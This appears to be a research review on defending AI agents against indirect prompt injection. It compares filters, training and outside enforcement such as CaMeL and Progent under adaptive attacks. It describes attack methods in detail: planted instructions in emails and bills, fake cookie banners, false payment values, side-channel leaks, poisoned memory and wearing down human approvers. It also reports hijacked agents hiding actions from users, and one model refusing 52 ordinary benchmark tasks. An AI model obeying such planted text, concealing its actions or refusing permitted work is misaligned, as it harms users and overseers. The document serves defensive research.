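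Paul and Nandy's results leave it unclear how often layers fail together. With all four controls in place, 3.4% of attacks on the agents' coordination succeeded, compared with the roughly 1.3% expected if the controls had failed independently. On the other three routes, fewer attacks succeeded than would be expected from independent failures. Tracking attacks stage by stage, as Wang (2026) did in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, could help answer this question. He planted a traceable token in 950 agent runs and recorded whether the attack reached the model, persisted, passed to another agent and led to an action. A company that tests each stage this way can find out which layers stop attacks.

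Xiang and colleagues respond to the worry about shared weaknesses by arguing that a fixed structure reduces what each model has to resist. The agent may read any text during any task, but the judge reads only a short record in a known format, so an attacker can no longer send it a page of persuasive argument. The judge also gives a limited answer, and developers can more easily train and test a model for this narrower job.

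The attacker can still choose some of the values in the record, such as the package name or the supplier's new account number. A well-chosen package name will look relevant to the task, and a fraudulent account number looks much like a legitimate one. A judge with a narrow view has little evidence for assessing these values, so the company still needs a list of approved packages, a register of accounts or a person who will check.

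## Which defences hold against attackers who adapt

Most of the low attack success rates that designers report come from static benchmarks, whose attacks predate the defence. Real attackers act after the defence is in place, so they can read about it or notice which of their emails fail, and then write something different. Researchers call an attack adaptive when its author designs or adjusts it with knowledge of the defence.

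A static benchmark measures an average, while an adaptive attacker looks for a maximum. Let s(a) be the share of attempts in which attack text a succeeds against a given defence. A benchmark with n attacks reports

(s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n

whereas the attacker wants

max s(a), over every text a that the attacker could write

A filter can reduce the average success rate of a benchmark's attacks to zero by learning the phrases they share, yet still leave the success rate of the strongest possible attack close to one.

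Some years ago, many defences for image classifiers did well against fixed attacks but broke once somebody adapted the attack, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recall in *AutoDojo*. A later study broke thirteen more defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, so a weak adaptive test can also mislead.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models. They tested twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each. Their methods included automated search, reinforcement learning and an online competition with more than 500 participants. Two of the twelve defences protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The table shows the results of automated attacks on the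 other ten.

| Defence | What it does | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prepared attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Applies a later version of SecAlign's training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter incoming text | Over 90% for each |
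| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether outside text distracts a detector model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The rates in the table show that these earlier figures were a poor guide to how the defences perform against attackers who adapt. The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues largely kept the tests that each defence's designers had used. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the filters they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product.

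On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A company that tests its assistant only with an automated tool will therefore probably miss some attacks that a determined person would find.

Narisetty and colleagues report that a separate evaluation by Jia and colleagues found similar results. Optimised attacks on StruQ succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and attacks on SecAlign succeeded 46% of the time on one benchmark and 88% on another. The detector Attention Tracker had a perfect score on standard benchmarks for telling attacked text from clean text, but it missed 69% of the attacks on a different benchmark, and all of them after a trivial change to the attacks. The hidden-state probes described earlier should be treated with caution for this reason, since their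 main results are also scores for telling attacked text from clean text.

These results carry over only partly to the newest models. StruQ and MetaSecAlign were trained on attacks that their designers had prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, the only training that gave real robustness generated new attacks during training, and even then it protected only against the kinds of attack it had used. OpenAI is attempting this sort of training with its automated attacker. Measuring how well the leading developers' models resist attacks requires attacking those models directly.

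### The public competition

Gray Swan did this on a large scale with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and the control of graphical interfaces. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In January 2025, CAISI had already seen new attacks raise the success rate against an agent running on a now outdated model from 11% to 81%.

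In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that hid it. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to look further.

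The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 averages over every attempt by every participant, skilled or not, so it is not comparable with the 4.7% that Gray Swan's own benchmark gave for the same model. If Opus 4.5 received an average share of the attempts, about 21,000, participants still hijacked it roughly a hundred times.

The number of successes grew in step with the number of attempts for every model, so participants did not run out of working attacks during the competition. This is consistent with the worry that a persistent attacker keeps making progress, but doesn't prove it, because participants could reword a successful attack or reuse it in another scenario, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the totals. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. The 13 models that participants successfully attacked included SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained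 specifically to resist injection.

The rules favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. "Upper bound" is a little strong, since more skilled attackers with more than three weeks might have succeeded more often.

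Developers have since replaced most of these models. Gray Swan has kept running the competition, with rounds up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest in which people attack complete agent products in the form customers use. The original competition tested how models respond to planted text, so it did not measure how many attacks the software around a product would have stopped.

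### Outside checks against an adaptive attacker

None of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was a fixed check on an agent's actions. Narisetty and colleagues, at the security company LaunchSafe, warn that confidence in such checks rests mostly on static benchmarks, as confidence in filters once did. They tested Progent, which compares each tool call with a set of rules. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ran the agent and also wrote Progent's rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the whole study three times.

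| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The agent ignored the injections in the office workspace even when undefended, so that setting lowers all three averages but provides no evidence about Progent's effect. Across the other two settings, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

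The adaptive attack unexpectedly did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think this is probably because they softened its wording to get past the model that updates Progent's rules, which made it less effective on the agent. The low success rate may therefore owe as much to the weakness of the attack as to the strength of the defence. They also note that they tested only one weak model and one hand-written attack template on a small sample of tasks, and did not try an optimised attack. Another reason for caution is that LaunchSafe builds its products on outside enforcement. Still, the result agrees with adaptive tests by Progent's designers, who used a stronger model and reported attack success rates between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%.

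*AutoDojo* makes a broader comparison, giving a language model six rounds to rewrite an injection against ten defences, including filters and outside checks. The attacking model is not told which defence it faces and receives only the success rate of each version. The results below are for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Type | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
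| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plan check combined with a model that removes injections | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time, no more often than the unadapted attack. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall. The filters were still vulnerable with a newer model, as attack success rose from zero to 8.2% with PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

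One successful attack on PIGuard was much like the false account number in the invoice example. A user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had added text to the bill that read like an ordinary notice of new payment details. The filter passed the bill on unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

The filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Adaptive attacks on these tasks got past the three filters in the table about half the time. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time in any category of task. However, this part of AgentDojo has only four tasks that leave the choice of action to outside content. Progent and DRIFT also often allowed the agent only to read during these tasks, which stops it from doing what the user asked.

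Several of the *AutoDojo* researchers helped design ROPE, DRIFT or PIGuard. They reported poor results for PIGuard, which is a sign of honesty, but their good result for ROPE is still not independent evidence. The study also used a low-budget attacker. When Ma and colleagues told it why each attempt had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it concentrated on evading the filter and wrote text that was less effective on the agent. A skilled person would probably make better use of the same information. The comparison is therefore good evidence that outside checks withstand a modest attacker better than filters do, but much weaker evidence about an expert attacker.

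### A protocol for harder tests

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for testing outside checks more severely. The attacker knows the rules and may use four methods:

- text that software has optimised against the check in use;
- content that obtains a trusted provenance label it should not have;
- pressure on the person who approves risky actions;
- side channels, which reveal private data through a system's behaviour, such as whether a program stops with an error.

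The last of these is a known weakness. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system.

Testers would report the attack success rate, the share of tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval and how much extra computing the check needs. Without the count of approval requests, a check that referred every decision to the user could look perfect.

Most of this protocol has not been run yet. LaunchSafe's single template covered a small part of it, and *AutoDojo* added automated optimisation by an attacker who does not know the rules. Neither test put pressure on real people who approve actions.

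### When a model updates the rules

Narisetty and colleagues aimed their attack at Progent's updater, the language model that proposes new rules during a task, because it is the only part of the defence that reads untrusted text. If hostile text causes the updater to treat a harmful call as part of the task, the ordinary code that enforces the rules may then allow that call. An updater also makes the whole check harder to verify.

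Progent refers any wider permission for approval, so its protection depends on whoever gives that approval. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and judges each one independently. At least one harmful request then gets through 10% of the time if the agent makes one, 19% if it makes two and 65% if it makes ten. An injection could therefore succeed by making the agent ask repeatedly. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, suggest a fixed limit on approval requests per task, after which the software refuses automatically. In their simulation, human review with no other check eventually let a severe action through in every attack. A limit of one request reduced this to 17.3% of attacks. The simulation relied on assumptions about the reviewer's accuracy and fatigue, so its results do not predict how real reviewers would behave.

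There is still little direct evidence that updaters fail. The attack on Progent's updater failed, and Progent resisted the attacks in *AutoDojo* with its updater running. DRIFT gives more reason for concern. It uses a model during the task to judge whether instructions in tool results conflict with the user's request. *AutoDojo*'s attacks more than doubled their success rate against it on each of the three main models, though the rate never exceeded 9.0%. Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks were generally more effective when a defence relied on a model in this way.

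CaMeL and ROPE avoid the problem of attackers who adapt because no model can change their rules once the agent has read outside text, but this makes them somewhat less flexible.

### Attackers who change the action

An attacker might get past a fixed rule by changing the tool call, though better wording will not help. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 versions of harmful calls and tested them against several outside monitors. A simple list of permitted tools allowed 27. A monitor with careless checks on the arguments allowed 18, a more careful one allowed six, and one that tied each permission to the task allowed one. These figures come from running the monitors' code, so they do not depend on guesses about how a model behaves.

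The same study shows that static tests can also mislead about outside checks. When two small Qwen models faced fixed attacks, the careless monitor let through 10% of attacks with one model and 21% with the other, while the careful monitor let through 9% and 22%. The two monitors would have scored about the same on a static benchmark, although the careless one had three times as many holes that an attacker could find.

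The monitor that tied permissions to the task let through 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks in these runs, even though the models proposed the attacker's call 64% and 84% of the time. The attacks that got through all came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report and the attacker wanted the report to contain a falsehood. Among the softer defences, spotlighting combined with a detector stopped every static attack with the larger model.

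An attacker can also choose a goal that the rules already permit. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether such attacks could still succeed, and a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues at Amazon suggests that they often can. It tests attacks that change a value in a call the task needs, as the false account number does. Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% of the time with Progent. On the two models the team examined closely, Progent blocked only eight of 116 harmful calls. CaMeL, with rules about where important values may come from, reduced the success rate to 1.3%, but its agent completed so few ordinary tasks that inactivity may explain part of the reduction.

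Nobody had tuned these attacks to Progent or CaMeL, so the test was not fully adaptive. An attacker who did tune them could presumably succeed at least as often. A language model wrote the Progent rules in this test, and a company could improve on them by adding a permanent rule about registered accounts.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, provides less favourable evidence for outside checks. It tested versions of Progent and a design like CaMeL that had been adapted to agents that work through a command line. Neither measurably improved security against a set of 20 attacks, while a model-level defence did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1% under Progent. The paper limits its conclusion to its own adaptations. They may not have helped because permission to run commands covers so many actions that a rule about which tool an agent may use restricts very little. Whatever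 the cause, a company cannot assume that a published design will remain as protective after engineers adapt it to a different kind of agent.

### The experiment that would decide it

Independent teams used different methods to break defences based on prompts, filters or training on prepared attacks, which is strong evidence against relying on such defences. Models from the leading developers resist attacks much better, but participants in the public competition hijacked every one they attacked.

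There is a good argument for outside enforcement, but few hard tests of it. By design, a fixed rule gives the same result for a given tool call however the injection is worded. A working product also needs correct labels, complete rules and no unguarded tools, and only small or low-effort attacks have tested whether products meet these conditions. It is plausible that outside checks resist an expert attacker better than models do, but nobody has shown this.

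A decisive experiment would test the same strong model in three setups against skilled people and automated attackers who have full knowledge of the defence. The first setup would have no outside checks, the second would have rules that stay fixed once the user has made the request, and the third would add a model that updates those rules. Some of the attackers' goals would require a forbidden action, and others would require only a false value in a permitted action. The testers should also let attackers submit tool calls directly, as if they had already taken over the model. If the fixed rules still stopped every forbidden action, no injection could get past them by persuading the model. If many forbidden actions got through, outside checks would have failed against adaptive attackers, as filters did before them.

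Comparing the second and third versions would show how much an updater weakens security. The attack goals that need only a false value would show how much a company still depends on the model's judgement even when its rules work perfectly. The new contest on complete agent products comes closest to this design, but it will answer these questions only if the organisers record whether the model or an outside check stopped each attack.

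## What outside checks cost and what they miss

A rule that no attacker can get around may still be a poor defence. It may stop the agent from finishing its work, or it may allow the action that does the harm. Researchers have measured the first problem much better than the second.

### Tasks that change midway

In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent can predict both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens anything. But suppose the bank replies that payments over $500 need a one-time code, which it has just emailed to the user. The agent now has to find the email, read the code and enter it. CaMeL writes its whole program from the user's request, so the program won't include these steps unless the planning model predicted them. Permissions that a model drafted at the start may not cover the inbox either.

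In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) use surprises like this one to test whether defences leave an agent useful. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to replan. On the other 91, an agent that sticks to its first plan loses little useful work and avoids any attack that adds a step. Xiang and colleagues, who share an author with *AgentDyn*, repeat the count and argue that such benchmarks create "a false sense of utility and security". AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from outsiders, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions, and would therefore ignore the bank's message about the code, can still score well.

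Permissions, like plans, go out of date. In an AgentDojo task that Xiang and colleagues discuss, a user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the right channels. The details are in a message in someone's inbox. Least privilege would allow one invitation and a few named channels, but the names aren't available to the software until the agent has read the message.

### AgentDyn's results

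AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub software projects and daily life. Solving each task requires the agent to change its plan and involves at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, with 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Pairing the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 security cases. The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent.

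| Defence | Type | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filter | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 0% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | Plan check with a model that can revise it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | Rules on tool calls | 6.7% | 1.7% |
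| CaMeL | Program fixed in advance | 0% | 0% |

The low attack rates in the bottom half of the table mean little, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. Two of the filters did as badly as the outside checks because they could not tell helpful instructions from hostile ones. Progent struggled with the number of tools. Li and colleagues found that the model drafting its rules misjudged which tools a task would need, and that these errors accumulated until the agent had almost no tools left to use. Progent did somewhat better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where its agent completed 25.0% of tasks, about half as many as the same model completed without a defense.

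CaMeL scored zero with every model. A fixed plan should do badly on tasks that require replanning, but CaMeL probably also scored poorly because it hadn't been adapted to the tasks. Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each setting. They also classify 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request. A well-adapted CaMeL might have completed a few of those if its plans had allowed for interruptions such as the one-time code.

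Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence, because Meta's SecAlign model completed 55.0% of tasks and only 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded. These figures give weaker support than they appear to, because the model that Meta started from completed only 10.0% of the tasks, and training against injection is unlikely to explain so large a rise. Adaptive attacks on the same SecAlign family have also succeeded 96% of the time. Li helped to design DRIFT, the best of the outside checks here, although he also helped to design PIGuard.

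A design can allow replanning and still keep hostile text away from the planner. In AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, the main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the email or web page in its own context and returns only values in an agreed format, such as a date or an amount. Ordinary code checks these values, and the main agent uses them to choose its next step. On AgentDojo, AgentSys completed 64.4% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent's 63.5%, and attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time. The shorter context may have helped, because models perform worse when old tool results pile up. But AgentDojo has six replanning tasks, so this result doesn't establish that AgentSys would perform well on AgentDyn.

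### CaMeL at a computer screen

Some agents work from screenshots and click as a person would. CaMeL seems unsuited to this, because its planning model must never see anything an outsider could have written. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of CaMeL's designers, tests writing all the plan's branches in advance.

At each decision point, one quarantined model describes the screen and a second answers a yes-or-no question from the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. About half of the steps in a plan never run, because they deal with situations that don't arise.

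The team tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Their main result is that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure covers only the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defense, and it counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the share was 28%. A benchmark allows repeated attempts because it resets the computer each time, but an assistant that has paid the wrong bill can't start again. The 109 tasks were also probably among the easier ones, because the undefended agent had to complete each within 15 steps.

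Foerster and colleagues also report that a small model, UI-TARS, completed 29.0% of tasks with CaMeL and 24.4% without it. The defended figure allows three attempts. Counting only first attempts gives about 22%, slightly below the undefended rate, even with a much larger model writing the plans. Adapting FIDES gave similar completion rates but used about 30 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with about twice as many for CaMeL, because FIDES calls the planner again at every step.

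### CaMeL with several agents

In many products, a lead agent hands subtasks to specialist agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group.

In the demonstration, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent returns the records, one of which contains a planted instruction. The lead agent's planning model never reads the instruction, but its program inserts the summary into the message for the notification agent. The notification agent treats that message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' data to an outsider. Every agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text was treated as trusted once it passed from one agent to another.

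The team's solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message that one agent sends another into two parts. The instruction part may not depend on any tool's output. Everything else is sent as labelled variables, which the receiving planning model cannot read. The team tested this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and running 949 attacked cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

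| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Newer models lose less performance under CaMeL, which supports its designers' hope that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning. Fable 5 lost little on the tasks it attempted, but this result is uncertain because it refused the other 52 outright, possibly classifying them as a security test. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points. No attack had succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL reduced its performance without preventing any attacks. However, the attacks were static, and a skilled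 attacker would probably do better. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only eight points.

Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. In some cases, a specialist agent had no data for the dates the user wanted and returned data for nearby dates instead. The lead agent's program had no step to detect this, so it carried on.

### False values in permitted actions

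Other problems would remain even if the agent completed every task. For AgentDojo's payments, CaMeL uses a rule that allows a transfer only if the user supplied the recipient and the recipient may see the payment details. Xiang and colleagues imagine a user who asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers he bought from a certain shop. If the agent looks up the price online, planted text can raise the amount, and the rule allows the payment because it restricts only the recipient. The same rule would block a harmless request to pay the bill in an email, because the recipient's details come from the email, not the user.

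A false value can also decide which of several permitted actions the agent takes. If a user wants a hike booked for tomorrow unless it rains, and cinema tickets otherwise, a false weather report can determine which one the agent books. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and tested it on their own system by placing a fake cookie banner inside an advert. Nearly any plan for using the web includes a step for closing such banners, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. Checking the page's underlying code detected the fake banner in static adverts but missed it in adverts that could also disguise themselves in the code. A second model could not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without also disrupting ordinary tasks. Rules about tool calls help little, because an instruction to click at a certain point doesn't show what is on the screen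 there.

Defenders can reply that the attacker is now confined to actions already in the plan. An attacker can get an agent to click a fake banner with one lie, but redirecting a bank transfer would take several lies that are consistent with each other and with a plan the attacker can't see. Better engineering can also block false values wherever the company has its own record of the right ones, such as a register of accounts or a purchase order. When outside text is the only source, as with the price of the flowers, a spending cap can limit the loss, but no rule can verify the price.

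### Misleading answers

If planted text makes an assistant leave an urgent deadline out of a summary, the assistant has taken no action that a rule could block. Narisetty and colleagues accept this limit and treat a harmful statement as a failure of content, separate from the failures of authorisation that outside checks address. The distinction is clear inside the software but less clear in an office, where a manager who reads a false summary may then make a bad payment themselves.

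Xiang and colleagues offer a partial solution for facts whose location is known in advance. If a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, a model can write a short program that accepts a figure only from the right cell of the right table and checks that it is a number. Planted sentences elsewhere on the page then have no effect. The program can't help if the attacker controls the table, or if the question is one like which hotel is nicest, which no single cell can answer.

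They also think that an agent that notices an injection in a document and ignores it often shouldn't believe the rest of the document. Model training leaves this question open. A product could at least tell the reader that one of the sources contained an attack. Outside enforcement works on actions, so beyond such measures, protecting a free-text answer depends on the judgement of a model or the reader.

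### What an agent's steps reveal

A manager might ask the assistant to confirm a supplier's order unless the confidential files contain a cheaper bid. The confirmation includes nothing from those files, so a rule about who may read each piece of data would allow the assistant to send it. But a supplier who expects a confirmation and doesn't get one can guess that a cheaper bid exists. The information leaks through a side channel, which here is the assistant's choice of whether to send the confirmation.

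An outsider who can distinguish n outcomes learns at most log₂ n bits from each run, or one bit if the outcome is yes or no. These bits can add up over repeated runs. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3, so 14 well-chosen yes-or-no observations can identify it.

Software that tracks labels can also miss this kind of dependence. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a weakness that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in CaMeL's interpreter, which the following sketch illustrates:

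```
urgent = no                     # label: trusted
if the email mentions a deadline:
    urgent = yes                # label: outside sender
```

If the email mentions no deadline, the last line never runs, and the value "no" keeps its trusted label even though the email determined it. The same three researchers found that CaMeL can leak information when it retries a failed program, since whether a rule blocked the program may depend on private data. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it inherits the labelling weakness. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs for outside enforcement and found that most protect less well against leaks and side channels than against harmful actions.

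Engineers can fix the labelling weakness by applying the condition's label to every value that a branch might change. They can't remove the whole leak without forbidding visible actions that depend on private data, and the manager asked for such an action.

### Wrong labels

A provenance label is only as reliable as whoever or whatever assigned it. Most designs treat everything the user enters as trusted, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user can be tricked into pasting hostile text. If someone pastes troubleshooting advice from a forum that contains an attacker's instructions, CaMeL's planning model treats it as the user's own words and may write the attacker's steps into the program. The interpreter, as designed, then runs the program exactly as written.

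Labels can also be too coarse. A web page may contain its owner's text, a visitor's comment and a stranger's advert. If the software gives the whole page one label, the advertiser gets the same level of trust as the owner. AgentDyn therefore puts its web attacks in adverts, whereas AgentDojo puts some of its web attacks in the owner's text.

Better engineering can correct many of these errors. Software can label parts of a page separately, keep labels attached when agents pass data to each other, and treat unlabelled data as untrusted. It could also mark pasted text so that the planning model doesn't process it as a request. But people often paste instructions because they want the agent to follow them, and a label recording that the text came from a forum doesn't show whether the user understood it.

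### Poisoned memory

Many assistants keep notes between sessions, so an attack in one session can take effect in a later one. Suppose the assistant summarises the inbox on Monday, believes the email about the supplier's new bank account and saves the number in its notes. On Friday the manager asks it to pay the supplier, and it takes the number from its notes. If the software treats the notes as the company's own records, the payment passes a rule that would have blocked it had the number come directly from an email. ROPE's proofs don't cover this case because they assume that protected records haven't been tampered with at the start.

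Narisetty and colleagues treat stored memory as untrusted for this reason. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against carrying an agent's conversation history into later calls, because it may contain text derived from untrusted sources. AgentSys keeps raw emails and web pages out of the main agent's memory, but Wen and colleagues designed it for memory within one task. A false account number in the right format could still get into the notes.

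The obvious fix is to save each note with its label, so that Monday's number still counts as a stranger's claim on Friday. This should work, but a note that combines a trusted fact with an untrusted one has to take the untrusted label. After a few months, much of what the assistant has learned may be labeled untrusted, and it would have to confirm those facts before acting on them.

### Asking the user

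When a rule can't decide, designers usually refer the decision to a person. That helps only if the person can see what is wrong.

| Problem | What the person approving sees |
|---|---|
| False value | A plausible account number, suspicious only beside the one on record |
| Misleading answer | Nothing, because the agent takes no action |
| Side channel | An ordinary email to a supplier |
| Pasted instructions | Steps that the person has already asked for |
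| Poisoned memory | An account number from the assistant's own notes |

People often miss the danger even when it is visible. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, paid testers stopped about one in seven of the commands, and only about one in twenty late in a session. A manager approving payments from a real account may be more careful, but also has less practice at spotting an attack. If one request in a thousand is hostile and the manager sees 50 a day, a hostile one arrives about once every four working weeks.

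It is also unclear how often an agent needs to ask the user for confirmation. In AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask, for example when a site required a one-time code. Li and colleagues then told them to finish every task without asking, because the pauses lowered their scores. The benchmark's completion rates therefore come from agents told not to ask, and they don't measure how many questions a real user would face.

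Some designs reserve the user's attention for important decisions. Progent asks only when a task needs wider permissions, and Claude Code's sandbox lets many commands run without a permission request. Another option is to ask the user to approve a plan at the start. Claude Code's users reject a far larger share of plans than of individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans. Users may not read the plans when CaMeL is used to operate a computer, where a plan has 213 lines and 40 branches. A manager would need a summary, and a model would probably have to write it.

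Xiang and colleagues compare a good agent to a new human assistant, who asks many questions in the first weeks and fewer after learning what the employer wants. An agent that works this way has to store what it learns, and an attacker who can write to that memory could teach the agent to stop asking.

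## What laws, standards and official guidance now ask for

Six government cybersecurity agencies advise that the people who design or run an AI agent, rather than the agent itself, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The advice appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which deals with untrusted content more directly than any of the laws discussed below.

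Governments have so far addressed hijacked agents mainly through voluntary guidance. The laws that carry penalties use general terms such as "cybersecurity" and leave companies to work out what those terms require of an agent.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. It wrote the document with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and groups more than a hundred recommended practices by whether they mostly concern developers, vendors or operators of agents. An "operator" here is a deployer, and a "developer" is whoever builds the agent, which may not be the company that trained the model.

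The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models. In one example, an attacker puts instructions in phishing emails so that an agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware. They add that outside data sources such as web search can expose agents to indirect injection.

They put more weight on privileges and call strict adherence to least privilege "critical". One of their scenarios closely resembles the invoice assistant. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and emails to suppliers, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's privileges, which let the attacker change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time, because the logs show a trusted agent acting within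 its permissions.

Several of the recommendations concern the model and what it reads:

- a clear instruction hierarchy in the prompt;
- training on synthetic adversarial examples;
- filters for prompt injection, and validation of all inputs;
- checks on tool results for malicious instructions.

The agencies also want the agent to assess how far it can trust each data source, which leaves part of the decision to the model. They claim only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and the adaptive attacks on filters described earlier support that caution.

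Other recommended controls would work even if the model followed every hostile instruction it read. The most important is a central policy decision point, a single service that approves or denies each request when the agent makes it. Software that checks permissions only at startup may keep relying on an approval that is no longer safe. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent keeps using stored approvals after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

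The agencies also ask for constraints that agents "cannot override", a ban on agents changing their own privileges, logs that agents can't write to, and an approved list of tools. Together with the decision on each request, these come close to a reference monitor, though the agencies say much less about keeping the check small enough to verify. Some of the guardrails they recommend are themselves machine learning models.

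In the invoice example, a company that followed this advice would probably stop attack (a), the order to forward confidential files. Least privilege would deny the assistant access to the files, and the agencies list outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need a human checkpoint.

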